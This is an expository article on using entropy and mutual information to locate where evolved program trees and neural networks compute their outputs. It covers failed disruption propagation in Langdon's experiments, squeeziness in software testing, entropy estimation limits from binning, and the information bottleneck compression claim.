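# Information-flow measures for locating where a learned system computes its output

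## What does it mean to find where a system computes its output?

Information-flow measures are quantities from information theory, such as entropy and mutual information, that researchers calculate at individual parts of a system to trace how it turns its input into its output. Claude Shannon published the underlying theory in 1948 as a mathematics of communication, and neuroscientists, biologists and computer scientists have since applied it in their own fields. The measures matter most for systems that nobody designed part by part. A programmer who writes a sorting routine can point to the line that compares two numbers, but someone who evolves a program or trains a neural network gets a system that gives good answers and must then work out which of its operations produce them.

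Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, give practical reasons for finding where a network computes its output. People might trust a network more if they could see which neurons serve which function. A network with separate modules also seems less prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old skill during training on a new task.

### Two kinds of learned system

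In genetic programming, each program is a tree. The leaves hold input values or constants, each inner node applies one operation to the values from the nodes directly below it, and the root produces the output. The main experiments in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) began with 500 random trees, built from four logic gates (AND, OR, NAND and NOR) and six input bits. A tree's score was the number of the 64 possible input combinations for which it gave the correct answer. To select each parent, the software drew seven trees at random and kept the one with the highest score. Crossover then made a child by replacing a random subtree of one parent with a random subtree from another. Over tens of thousands of generations, such trees can grow to more than a hundred million nodes in some runs.

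A neural network arranges its neurons in layers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds them up, and squeezes the sum into a fixed range. In the standard network in Hintze and Adami's study, the 784 pixels of a handwritten numeral feed 20 hidden neurons with values between −1 and 1, which feed ten output neurons, one per numeral. The most active output neuron gives the answer. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how the error would change with each weight and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Hintze and Adami stopped training when the network recognised 95% of the images or reached a set number of passes through the data.

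Here, *node* means one operation in a tree or one neuron in a network. A tree node feeds exactly one other node, so its value can reach the root by only one path, whereas a hidden neuron usually feeds every neuron in the next layer.

### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

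Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy and a coin with two heads has 0. A variable with n possible values has at most log₂ n bits of entropy, and it has exactly that much when all n values are equally likely. The same formula applied to pairs of values gives the joint entropy H(X,Y).

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Mutual information is the uncertainty that knowing Y has removed:

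$$H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) - H(Y)$$

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

Adami (2011), in *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology*, calculates entropy, conditional entropy and information from a small table of counts. In 33 sequenced genes for transfer RNA from the bacterium *E. coli*, position 28 holds the letter A five times, C 17 times, G five times and T six times. Its entropy is 1.765 bits, a little under the 2 bits it would have if all four letters were equally common. Position 41 has an entropy of 1.795 bits, and learning the letter at position 28 reduces this by about 0.64 bits. Position 42 pairs with position 28 in the folded molecule, so in these data one letter determines the other and the conditional entropy is zero. Adami takes having information about something to mean being able to predict it better than chance.

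Mutual information is symmetric, so I(X;Y) equals I(Y;X). A high value can occur because X affects Y, Y affects X, or a third variable affects both.

The same quantities describe what training does to the digit network. With random weights, its answer barely depends on the numeral shown, so the conditional entropy of the answer given the numeral is nearly as large as the entropy of the answer, and the mutual information is close to zero. In a perfectly trained network, the numeral determines the answer, so the conditional entropy is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the numerals, about 3.3 bits if all ten are equally common.

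The example further on also needs conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), which is what Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008) point out in *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* that it can be smaller or larger than I(X;Y). It is smaller when Y and Z carry the same information about X, and larger when only the combination of Y and Z reveals something about X. Their example of the larger case is XOR (exclusive or), which gives 1 when its two input bits differ and 0 when they agree.

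### Why information about the output never appears along the way

The data processing inequality is a theorem about chains. Suppose that Z depends on X only by way of Y, as a second layer depends on the input only by way of the first. Then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

No operation on Y, however clever, can add information about X. For a deterministic operation f, one whose output follows with certainty from its input, the bookkeeping is exact:

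$$H(f(X)) = H(X) - H(X|f(X))$$

The information an operation loses is the uncertainty about its input that remains once its output is known. Ordinary arithmetic often loses information. *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2022) gives the example of 3 + 5 and 2 + 6, which both equal 8, so the 8 alone doesn't reveal which pair was added. A 32-bit addition takes in up to 64 bits of information and returns at most 32. Only reversible operations, which never map two inputs to the same output, lose no information.

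In the 2017 paper, Langdon writes that the entropy of a program step cannot be higher than that of its inputs. This is true of the inputs taken jointly, but a step can have higher entropy than each input alone. For example, suppose two AND gates take four independent fair bits and feed an OR gate. Each AND has an entropy of 0.811 bits, and the OR has 0.989. The bound still holds because the two ANDs together have 1.623 bits, but a node-by-node chart would show entropy rising towards the root.

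As a system processes its input, information about the input can only stay the same or shrink. In a deterministic system, information about the output stays constant. All the values that cross any cut between input and output together determine the output, so their mutual information with the output equals the output's entire entropy. This is as true of the raw pixels as of the last hidden layer. A search for the first layer that contains information about the output would therefore stop at the input, before the system has computed anything.

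Looking at single parts in place of complete layers does produce places where information seems to appear, and these can mislead. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, describe a network in which one node holds a message bit M and another generates a random bit Z. One connection carries M XOR Z and another carries Z. Neither value by itself has any mutual information with M, yet the node that receives both can XOR them and get M back. Measured connection by connection, the message disappears and then returns from nowhere. (The random bit also shows that entropy can grow inside a system with its own source of randomness. Information about M cannot.)

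### Four senses of "where"

If the information is present from the start, "where the output is computed" must refer to something about a part other than whether it contains that information. The phrase has at least four possible meanings.

A part of a system *holds* information about the output if its mutual information with the output is above zero, but this doesn't show that the system uses that information. In *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2021) analysed small artificial brains evolved on a computer. They warn that a set of nodes can predict a later state by coincidence, only because it mirrors the set that causes that state. In some cases, the coincidence can be identified from the wiring because no connection leads from the set to what it predicts.

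A part may *pass information on* from the input to the output. This requires more than holding information, since a hidden neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero can hold a lot of it but pass none on. Hintze and Adami treat the digit network as two channels in a row, from input to hidden layer and from hidden layer to output. To transmit the numeral without error, the hidden layer must have at least as much entropy as the numerals.

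A part may *transform* information, but it is hard to say what counts as transforming it. A plain wire transforms nothing, and a NOT gate only relabels its input. In *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification*, Lizier, Flecker and Williams (2013) reserve the term "modification" for the non-trivial combination of two or more sources, rather than fetching, moving or translating one. The standard illustration is the cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update by the same simple rule, based on their own state and their neighbours'. In their 2008 framework, Lizier and colleagues measured storage, transfer and modification at every cell and time step. They found storage in stationary patterns, transfer in moving patterns and modification where moving patterns collided. In the 2013 paper, they acknowledge that the index they used to detect the collisions was a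 heuristic, and propose replacing it with a measure based on synergy, the information that several sources provide only when read together.

Finally, a part may be *needed*, in the sense that the output would change if the part did. Recorded values alone cannot establish this, because it concerns what would happen if someone interfered with the system. Venkatesh and colleagues deliberately use only measures that an observer can compute from recordings, because intervening requires access to the system and changes the distributions being studied. Disabling a neuron that holds information may do no harm if other neurons hold the same information. Conversely, Hintze and Adami note that a neuron that holds no information can still upset the output once an experimenter feeds noise into it.

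### Three bits, two gates

A small program is enough to distinguish the four senses. Let A, B and C be independent fair bits, and let the output be (A XOR B) AND C. As a tree, the program has three leaves, an XOR node above A and B, and an AND node at the root. The output is 1 for two of the eight equally likely input combinations, so it is 1 with probability 1/4 and its entropy is 0.811 bits.

| Stage | Values present | Joint entropy (bits) | Information about the output (bits) |
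|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A, B, C | 3 | 0.811 |
| After XOR | XOR node, C | 2 | 0.811 |
| After AND | Output | 0.811 | 0.811 |

The third column falls by 1 bit at the XOR gate and by 1.189 bits at the AND gate. These drops show where different inputs merge and can no longer be told apart downstream. At the XOR gate, two input pairs lead to each output (0,1 and 1,0 both give 1, for instance), and the lost bit is which pair went in. At the AND gate, an output of 1 identifies both inputs, so all the loss comes from outputs of 0. Three input pairs lead to a 0, which leaves log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty three quarters of the time, or 1.189 bits on average.

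The last column does not move. Everything that the two gates discarded was irrelevant to the answer.

The size of an entropy drop at a gate does not measure how much computing the gate does, as two variations on the program show. If we replace the XOR gate with a wire that carries A and ignores B, the program computes A AND C, a different function with one operation fewer, but its joint entropies are still 3, 2 and 0.811 bits. If we instead keep the XOR gate and carry A along beside its result, B can be recovered and the entropy stays at 3 bits, even though the XOR has taken place. An entropy profile shows where information is deleted, but we cannot tell from it whether a gate combined a bit with another or the program discarded the bit.

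Now take the parts one at a time. The last row adds a spare copy of C that feeds nothing.

| Part | Information about the output by itself (bits) | The same, once the other values in the calculation are known (bits) | Input combinations, of 8, on which flipping the part changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| C | 0.311 | 0.5 | 4 |
| XOR node | 0.311 | 0.5 | 4 |
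| Unused copy of C | 0.311 | 0 | 0 |

If C is 0, the output is known, and if C is 1, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. On average, this leaves half a bit of uncertainty, so C gives 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of information about the output. The same is true of the XOR node. The output is 1 a quarter of the time whether A is 0 or 1, so A alone gives no information about it, and neither does B alone.

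If we used the first column of numbers to locate where the output comes from, we would be wrong about three of the five parts. We would conclude that A and B play no role, although flipping either one changes the output whenever C is 1, which is as often as flipping C or the XOR node changes it. We would also rank the unused copy level with C itself. The increase from 0 at A and B individually to 0.311 bits at the XOR node does reflect a real change, because the gate puts into one node information that was previously available only from two. The gate creates no information about the output, since A and B together already hold the same 0.311 bits, but an observer who can look at only one node at a time gains a great deal. A separate family of measures, called usable information, quantifies how much a limited observer can extract.

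The second column fixes most of these problems. A, B and C each give half a bit about the output when the other two are known, and the spare copy drops to zero. But someone has to choose which nodes to condition on, and the result depends on that choice. A still gives nothing when only C is known, and it gives 0.311 bits when only B is known. With three inputs one can try every combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each added node. Even the second column does not single out the parts that transform information, since C, an input that transforms nothing, has the same half bit as the XOR node.

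All of these values also depend on how often each input occurs. If the program stays the same but A is 1 nine times in ten, B predicts the XOR node quite well, and B's mutual information with the output rises from zero to 0.172 bits. Flipping B changes the output exactly as often as before.

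## Where do evolved programs lose information?

William Langdon, a computer scientist at University College London, keeps evolving program trees long after they have solved their task, and he uses information loss to explain why most changes to these trees make no difference. Almost every operation, such as a 32-bit addition, returns less information than its inputs can hold, so Langdon pictures each one as an information funnel. A tree is then a stack of funnels, each emptying into the next on the way to the root.

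Altering a value deep inside the tree affects the output only if every operation on the path to the output passes the change on. If one operation gives the same result as it would have without the alteration, everything above it receives the usual values and the output stays the same. Langdon calls this failed disruption propagation. Software engineers call it failed error propagation when a fault corrupts a program's internal state but the output is still correct. Failed propagation makes programs robust, but it also hides bugs from testers. In evolution, it stops genetic changes from affecting the fitness score, so selection cannot favour the good ones or remove the bad ones.

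### Ten trees that compute Fibonacci numbers

Langdon's 2022 experiment measured how often disruptions disappear. The task was to produce the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The leaves of a tree could be J, the position in the sequence (counted from 0), or one of the constants 0 to 3. The operations were addition, subtraction, multiplication and a function called SRF, which makes recursion possible. SRF takes two arguments. If the first is the number of a position that the tree has already worked out, SRF returns the tree's answer for that position, and otherwise it returns the second argument as a default. A very short tree can therefore solve the whole task:

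$$\text{SRF}(J-1,\;1) + \text{SRF}(J-2,\;0)$$

The evolved programs were all larger, because Langdon ran evolution for 1,000 generations with no limit on program size. Each of ten runs had a population of 50,000 trees, scored by their total error on the first 20 Fibonacci numbers. He took one tree from the end of each run. These ten trees had 771 to 131,159 nodes and were 33 to 663 levels deep. Five got all 20 numbers right.

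For each disruption, the software ran a tree on one of the 20 positions, replaced the value at one node with a random 32-bit integer, continued the calculation up to the root, and compared the output with the undisturbed one. The ten trees together have 487,186 nodes, so disturbing every node on every position required 9,743,720 disruptions. Of these, 99.7% had no effect on the output. Langdon also ran the experiment with the smallest possible disruption, adding 1 to the value at the node. The percentage of nodes that could affect the output was the same to three decimal places for both kinds of disruption in six of the ten trees, and differed only slightly in the other four.

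The pooled figure of 99.7% depends heavily on the size of the trees. In the smallest tree, 7.5% of the nodes (about 58) could change the output on at least one position, compared with 0.032% (about 17) in a tree of 53,305 nodes. If each tree counts equally, the average share of nodes without any effect is 98.7%. Much of the apparent robustness comes from the large amount of code that the trees accumulated far from their roots. The experiment also tested only momentary glitches, because SRF always fetched the undisturbed answers for earlier positions. A lasting fault would feed wrong answers into later positions.

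The disruptions died away roughly exponentially. The fraction that survived a further d levels was between e^(−d/3) and e^(−d/5), depending on the tree, so each level stopped 18% to 28% of the disruptions that reached it. A hundredfold reduction took 14 to 23 levels. Langdon concludes that a test can detect most errors of that kind from five to seven levels away. This seems optimistic given his decay rates. If these rates apply from the first level on, only 19–37% of disruptions survive five levels and 10–25% survive seven. It seems safer to say, as he does at the end of the paper, that most errors more than five to seven levels away are invisible.

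The few disruptions that reached the output mostly started within four to nine levels of the root. In three trees, more than 1% of them started over 20 levels down, but no +1 disruption that changed a tree's score travelled more than 31 levels.

### What stops a disruption

To find out what stopped the disruptions, Langdon looked at the cases in which adding 1 to a node had its last effect at the same place on all 20 positions. A fifth of these ended at a multiplication whose other input was zero. The rest ended at an SRF, nearly always because it returned its default value both with and without the disruption. Both mechanisms block small and large changes equally well, which explains why adding 1 and injecting a random integer gave such similar results. Overflow, where a result is too large for 32 bits, made little difference.

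Addition is not among these causes, even though 3 + 5 = 2 + 6 is the standard illustration of information loss. Getting from 3 + 5 to 2 + 6 requires changing both inputs, but a single disruption in a tree reaches only one input of each operation above it. If the other input of an addition stays the same, any change to the disrupted input changes the sum. The conditional entropy H(X,Y | X+Y) can be large, but H(X | X+Y, Y) is always zero. In a multiplication with Y = 0, however, the product is 0 for every X, so all the uncertainty about X remains. An operation such as addition can therefore lose a lot of entropy and still pass on every disruption that reaches only one of its inputs.

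The capacity of a 32-bit number also has little to do with these results. Only J varies between tests, and it has 20 equally likely values, so its entropy is 4.32 bits. The first 20 Fibonacci numbers are distinct except for the two initial 1s, so a correct output has an entropy of 4.22 bits. A tree that solves the task therefore loses just 0.1 bits of information about its input, yet hardly any disruption gets through it. This is possible because the entropy loss depends on the values the tree normally produces, while a disruption's survival depends on how the tree treats values it might never produce by itself. A disruption can disappear only if the tree loses some information, but the amount lost on normal inputs can be a poor guide to how often this happens.

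### Rounding in floating-point trees

Trees that calculate with decimal fractions lose information in another way. In *Dissipative Polynomials*, Langdon, Petke and Clark (2021) generated ten random trees, each with 12,500 additions and multiplications and between 305 and 504 levels. On average, half of the leaves were the input x, and the rest were constants between −1 and 1. In each tree, they swapped one subexpression for another and compared the output before and after at 1,001 values of x. Nine of the ten changes had no effect on the output at any of these values. The tenth, which was the closest to the root at 47 levels below it, altered 26 of the 1,001 outputs very slightly. The trees were generated without any selection, so their robustness cannot be a product of evolution.

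One of the nine changes shows how rounding can remove a difference. It replaced a leaf x with an expression of 67 nodes, which gave a different value everywhere except at x = 0. Two levels up, a multiplication shrank the average difference from about 1 to about 0.0001. The next operation added −0.801. A 32-bit floating-point number has only about seven significant digits. Because −0.801 took up the first of these, rounding removed some of the later digits that had held the difference. The old and new results became identical at 18 more values of x. Nine levels above the change they agreed at 205 values, and after 113 operations they agreed at every value.

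The floating-point changes got through about 100 levels on average, but we can't compare this directly with the five to seven levels in the integer trees. A floating-point change counted as surviving until the old and new results agreed for all 1,001 values of x, whereas the decay rates in the Fibonacci experiment are for single tests. With fewer tests, the floating-point changes would have disappeared sooner. Langdon and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that the depth at which changes disappear grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests.

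Results like these led Langdon (2021), in *Evolving Open Complexity*, to propose evolving complex programs so that most mutations occur within 10 to 100 levels of the program's environment, where a change can affect fitness. He sketches, but does not test, an open structure of 1,300 small programs in place of one deep tree. The programs average about nine levels high, and the gaps between them carry data without processing it. The upper end of his range looks far too deep for integer trees like those in the Fibonacci experiment, in which only 4–14% of disruptions would survive 10 levels and practically none would survive 100.

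### Predicting hidden errors in ordinary software

Most software is imperative, meaning it consists of commands that store and change values, and the same value can be used in several places. Langdon and Clark (2025) extend the study of failed disruption propagation to such code. Their main result is the title of their paper, *Deep Imperative Mutations have Less Impact*.

Software testers had already asked whether entropy could predict which errors stay hidden. In 2012, Clark and Hierons introduced a measure called squeeziness, the entropy that a piece of code loses between its input I and its output O:

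$$Sq = H(I) - H(O)$$

For deterministic code, squeeziness equals the conditional entropy H(I|O). *An Information Theoretic Notion of Software Testability* (Patel, Hierons and Clark, 2022) illustrates it with a function that multiplies the numbers on two dice. The 36 equally likely rolls have an entropy of 5.17 bits and the products have 4.04, so the squeeziness is 1.13 bits. An error can stay hidden only if the correct and corrupted states collide, meaning that they lead to the same output. In the dice example, two different rolls picked at random collide about 4% of the time.

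Androutsopoulos, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the relationship between conditional entropy and failed error propagation*, tested the idea on 30 programs with 7,140,000 test runs. On average, failed error propagation occurred in one test in ten. According to a talk by Hierons, one of the researchers (*Conditional Entropy and Failed Error Propagation in Software Testing*, 2017), they made mutants, copies of a program with one altered statement, and ran each program and its mutants on 5,000 random inputs. Among the runs in which the mutant's state differed from the original's just after the altered statement, they counted how often the output was the same. They then calculated how well five measures based on squeeziness ranked these frequencies.

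| What the measure covers | Rank correlation with hidden errors |
|---|---|
| All code after the fault, for every state that can occur there | 0.72 |
| The same, plus the code before the fault | 0.70 |
| All code after the fault, only for states reached by one particular path | 0.96 |
| The same, plus that path | 0.95 |
| Only the single path that the program follows after the fault | 0.03 |

A rank correlation of 1 means that two quantities put the cases in the same order. The last measure fails almost completely, although it covers exactly the statements that ran after the fault. This is probably because the correct and faulty states can take different branches, as Hierons points out, so a single path leaves out part of what happens. The two best measures account for which states reach the fault. Of the 30 programs, 17 were toy examples, but the third measure did even better on the 13 functions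 from real statistics packages, with a correlation above 0.99. This result required full information about entropies and errors, which would not be available for a large program.

Squeeziness is also unreliable for comparing programs with different numbers of possible inputs. *Normalised Squeeziness and Failed Error Propagation* (Clark, Hierons and Patel, 2019) gives the example of ten separate copies of a function, where the input also specifies which copy to use. The combined function loses as many bits as the original, but two random inputs are only a tenth as likely to collide, since they usually go to different copies. Dividing the loss by H(I) corrects for this. In simulations with inputs of varying size, the rank correlation with the probability of collisions was at least 0.92 for the normalised version and ranged from −0.2 to 0.67 for plain squeeziness.

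Patel and colleagues tested the measures on 18 small C programs. The normalised squeeziness of a complete program had a rank correlation of 0.77 with its share of hidden errors. This single number doesn't show where the losses occur, but it did about as well as the best statement-by-statement measure, which reached 0.78. Others reached only 0.43 and 0.52 because they gave every possible state at a statement the same weight, however often it occurred.

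In these studies, high squeeziness after a statement means that errors at that statement are likely to stay hidden. So if a program loses a lot of information downstream of a value, the exact value probably matters less to the output. This loss depends on what happens to the value later, so it is little evidence of how much computing the statement itself does.

### Constants and introns

Some parts of an evolved tree have no influence on the output. Langdon's 2017 study of logic-gate trees describes two ways this happens. A constant is a subtree that returns the same value on every test. For example, if D0 is an input bit, D0 AND (D0 NAND D0) always returns 0, because the NAND gate gives the opposite of D0. An intron is a subtree that cannot affect the output because the other input to its gate already determines the result. If one input of an AND gate is always 0, the gate always returns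 0, so the subtree that supplies the other input is an intron.

Langdon's entropy formula adds up the contributions of all 64 tests, so his figures are 64 times as large as the entropy of a node's value on a single random test:

$$S = -64\,(p\log_2 p + q\log_2 q)$$

Here p is the fraction of tests on which a node's value is 1, and q is the fraction on which it is 0. An input bit scores 64 bits, a gate with two different input bits scores 51.92, and a constant scores zero. An intron can have any score. For example, an input bit that feeds the blocked side of an AND gate still scores 64, the same as it does where the program depends on it. To recognise an intron from entropies, we have to look further up the tree, where the gate that blocks it is constant and so scores zero. Langdon classes code as ineffective if its path to the root passes through a node with zero entropy.

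Genetic changes inside an intron cannot alter the output as long as the value next to it stays fixed. Changes inside a constant can alter the output because the subtree may stop being constant, for instance if crossover replaces one D0 in the example with another input bit. In practice, evolved constants rarely broke. In a typical run, after all 500 trees had first reached a perfect score, 99.6% of new children (about 498 per generation) differed from their parent only in code below a constant, and about two of these scored below perfect. Crossover affected other code in only about two children per generation, of which an average of 0.8 scored below perfect.

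As a result, very little of a large tree affects its output. One tree from generation 400 had 15,495 nodes, of which only 111 were effective. In generation 4,000, the largest tree had 328,723 nodes, but the effective nodes of the entire population were within a shared region of 721 nodes around the root. Nearly all the trees had 82 of these in common.

A node with zero entropy can still matter. If a constant 1 feeds an AND gate, the gate passes on its other input, but if the constant were 0, the gate would always output 0. The program may well need the node to have this particular value, even though it doesn't need the node to vary. Low entropy can also result from the choice of tests. The task in the 2017 study was the 6-multiplexer, in which two of the six input bits are an address that selects which of the other four bits to output. If we ran a correct program only on the 16 tests with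 the address 00, both address bits would have zero entropy, and we might mistake them for dispensable constants, even though the program needs them to solve the full task.

Langdon avoided this problem by using all 64 possible inputs, so a subtree that looks constant in his trees is constant for every possible input. Testing every input is rarely feasible when the inputs are numbers. In a correct Fibonacci tree, the subtree SRF(1, 0) returns 0 at positions 0 and 1, and 1 at every later position. Its entropy is 0.47 bits over all 20 positions, but zero if we leave out the first two.

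### Does a large loss mark the decisive step?

A program has to reduce many possible inputs to a few possible outputs, but the largest drop in entropy does not reliably show where it computes its answer. All the variation from a huge subtree can end at an evolved constant, yet we could replace the whole subtree with a fixed 0 or 1 without changing the program's answers. A NOT gate at the root loses no entropy, but removing it would make every answer wrong.

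The size of the loss is a poor guide even among nodes that contribute to the output. Suppose the task is to say whether the product of the two dice is odd. One program multiplies the two numbers and checks whether the result is odd. Another checks whether each number is odd and combines the results with an AND gate, since a product is odd only if both factors are.

| Program | Loss in the first step (bits) | Loss in the second step (bits) | Total (bits) |
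|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply, then check the product | 1.13 | 3.23 | 4.36 |
| Check each die, then apply AND | 3.17 | 1.19 | 4.36 |

The total loss is the same because the task requires every correct program to start with 5.17 bits and end with 0.81. The programs differ only in how they divide the loss between steps, and the largest drop comes last in one and first in the other. In both, the step that combines the two dice loses less entropy than the step that checks numbers one at a time. If we consider combining the dice the decisive step, the largest drop does not identify it in either program. As in the earlier three-bit example, everything that either program discards is irrelevant to the answer, including what the AND gate discards, so we cannot sort the losses into waste removal and real computation.

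Disturbing a node tests more directly whether the output depends on it, but the results reflect the node's position as well as what it does. A change at the root always changes the output, whatever operation is there. If we added 0 to a finished program's result ten times, the ten useless additions would be among the most sensitive nodes in the tree. This effect may explain some of the clustering of sensitive nodes around the roots of the Fibonacci trees.

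## When does a measured entropy stop telling layers apart?

Langdon could calculate the entropies of his logic gates exactly because each gate returns 0 or 1 and he ran the trees on all 64 possible inputs. This is rarely possible for neural networks, because their neurons take continuous values, each layer has one value per neuron, and researchers usually test only a small sample of the possible inputs. Under these conditions, every layer can have the same measured entropy. A layer's measured entropy can also rise and fall during training even though the layer has neither gained nor lost information.

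### The estimate ceiling

Suppose a network has 12 binary inputs and all 4,096 input patterns are equally likely. If a layer responds to each input with a different pattern of activity, its entropy is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. A layer that copies the input, a layer with random weights and a fully trained layer all have an entropy of 12 bits as long as they keep the inputs distinct, so a chart of entropy by layer is flat.

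The entropy measured from N samples cannot exceed log₂ N bits, the estimate ceiling, because the most varied result possible is N patterns that occur once each. A measurement at the ceiling can be correct. The 4,096 patterns in the example are all the possible inputs, so 12 bits is the layer's true entropy. But 10,000 photographs are a tiny sample of all possible photographs, so if we measure log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits at a layer, we learn only how many photographs were used.

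Information about the correct answer has the same problem. If each of 10,000 images produces a different pattern, the pattern determines the label within the sample, and the measured mutual information equals the label's full entropy (3.3 bits for ten equally common classes). This would happen even with randomly assigned labels.

Estimates go wrong well before they reach the ceiling. The usual plug-in estimate treats the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, tested it on 1,000 samples of up to 20 independent random bits. The estimates began to fall short at about seven bits and levelled off near 10, although 20 fair bits have an entropy of 20. For reliable results, the number of samples has to grow almost with the square of the number of possible patterns. By this standard, 10,000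 images are enough for a layer of ten on-off neurons, and 800 samples for a layer of seven. A layer of 20 such neurons, the width of the hidden layer in Hintze and Adami's digit network, has about a million possible patterns.

In *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li and Liu (2019) studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. They measured each layer on 10,000 images of numerals or clothes. Although they sorted the neurons' values into only about three intervals for the whole range from −1 to 1, every convolutional layer had an entropy of 13.3 bits, the maximum for 10,000 images. In a network with five convolutional and four fully connected layers, every layer except the output had the same readings. Li and Liu conclude that convolutional layers capture almost all the information about the input and the label, and that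 these networks do not compress their input during training. The readings are weak evidence for either conclusion. A convolutional layer produces hundreds or thousands of values per image, so each image gets its own pattern even with three intervals per value, and the entropy stays at the maximum whether or not the layer is changing.

A constant subtree in an evolved program is the opposite extreme, with an entropy stuck at zero.

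### Why the true value is often infinite or constant

More data would not solve the problem for continuous neurons. Suppose a neuron computes h = tanh(wx), where x is any real number and the weight w is not zero. The tanh function squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, but it always increases, so different inputs give different outputs and x can be recovered exactly from the exact value of h. Since x has infinitely many digits, h carries infinitely many bits about it.

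If the inputs come from a finite set, the mutual information between the input and a layer is finite but constant. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that a deterministic network with activation functions like tanh gives each input its own pattern, except at weight values that random weights have zero probability of taking. The mutual information then equals the entropy of the input before, during and after training. This is true even of narrow layers, because two neurons can hold 4,096 different pairs of values if the differences between the pairs are small enough.

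The data processing inequality still holds here, but only trivially, because each layer carries as much information as the one before. ReLU, a common activation function, can lose information because it maps all negative inputs to 0, while leaving positive ones unchanged. With continuous inputs, however, the information that remains is usually still infinite.

To get finite numbers that differ between layers, researchers usually discretise. They divide each neuron's range into intervals, or bins, and record only which bin each value falls into. A layer's binned pattern follows with certainty from the input, so its mutual information with the input is simply its entropy:

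$$I(X;\text{Bin}(T)) = H(\text{Bin}(T)) \le d\,\log_2 m$$

Here T is the layer's activity, d is its number of neurons and m is the number of bins per neuron. With 30 bins, one neuron's measured entropy is at most 4.9 bits, and a layer of two neurons can reach at most 9.8. With three neurons the bins would allow 14.7 bits, but 4,096 inputs limit the entropy to 12.

When Goldfeld and colleagues measured the same network with smaller and smaller bins, the curves for all its layers converged to 12 bits, so any reading below 12 bits had resulted from the binning. The *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) caution that finite values generally depend on an additional choice, such as bins or injected noise.

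### How a saturated neuron appears to lose information

The table shows what happens to a single tanh neuron as its weight grows. The neuron receives one of eight equally likely inputs (±0.25, ±0.5, ±0.75 and ±1), and its output falls into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. The negative inputs give the same outputs as the positive ones, but with a minus sign.

| Weight | Outputs for 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 | Bins in use | Measured entropy (bits) |
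|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.012, 0.025, 0.037, 0.050 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.025, 0.050, 0.075, 0.100 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.245, 0.462, 0.635, 0.762 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.635, 0.905, 0.978, 0.995 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.848, 0.987, 0.999, 0.9999 | 4 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 0.987, 0.9999, 0.9999994, 0.999999996 | 2 | 1 |

The neuron distinguishes all eight inputs at every weight, so its true entropy is always 3 bits. With a tiny weight, the outputs cluster near zero and share the two middle bins. With a weight of 1, each output has its own bin. With a weight of 10, the neuron saturates, so its outputs lie near the limits of the range and share the two outermost bins. Networks usually start training with small weights that then grow, so a neuron can move down this table as it learns. Its measured information about the input then rises and later falls because of the binning.

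Later neurons can still use the small differences between saturated outputs. Suppose the neuron with weight 10 feeds a second one that computes tanh(100h − 99.2). The second neuron returns about −0.49 for the input 0.25, about 0.66 for the three larger inputs, and almost exactly −1 for all the negative inputs. With the same 30 bins, its measured entropy is 1.41 bits, compared with 1 bit for the first neuron. This increase doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the second neuron receives the exact value of h, not the bin.

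Saturation does destroy information when the computer rounds different outputs to the same number. With a weight of 20, 32-bit arithmetic returns exactly 1 for the inputs 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so later neurons receive the same value for all three. Whether a measured loss is real therefore depends on whether the bins are coarser than the network's numerical precision.

### The claim of a compression phase

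The dispute about these measurements began with a proposal by Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky in 2015 to chart networks on an information plane. The horizontal axis is I(X;T), the information that a layer T has about the input X, and the vertical axis is I(T;Y), the information it has about the correct label Y. Each layer is a point, and the point moves as the network learns. The theory behind the chart, the information bottleneck, treats a good layer as a compromise between forgetting the input and predicting the label. Formally, the layer should minimise

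$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where the number β sets how much the prediction matters compared with the compression.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested the idea on a small problem. The input was one of 4,096 equally likely 12-bit patterns, and the label was a yes-or-no property that depended on the pattern through a symmetrical rule. Their main network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 tanh neurons. They sorted each neuron's values into 30 equal bins, calculated both kinds of information over all 4,096 inputs, and repeated the training from 50 random starting points.

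During the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers' information about the label increased. Then, over thousands of epochs, their information about the input decreased. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase the compression phase and argued that it is largely why deep networks avoid overfitting (fitting the training examples so closely that they do poorly on new ones).

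Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the direction of improvement from a few examples at a time. After about 350 epochs, the random part of each step became much larger than the systematic part, and the weights moved randomly among settings with a low error. They reasoned that this movement erases details of the input that the network doesn't need.

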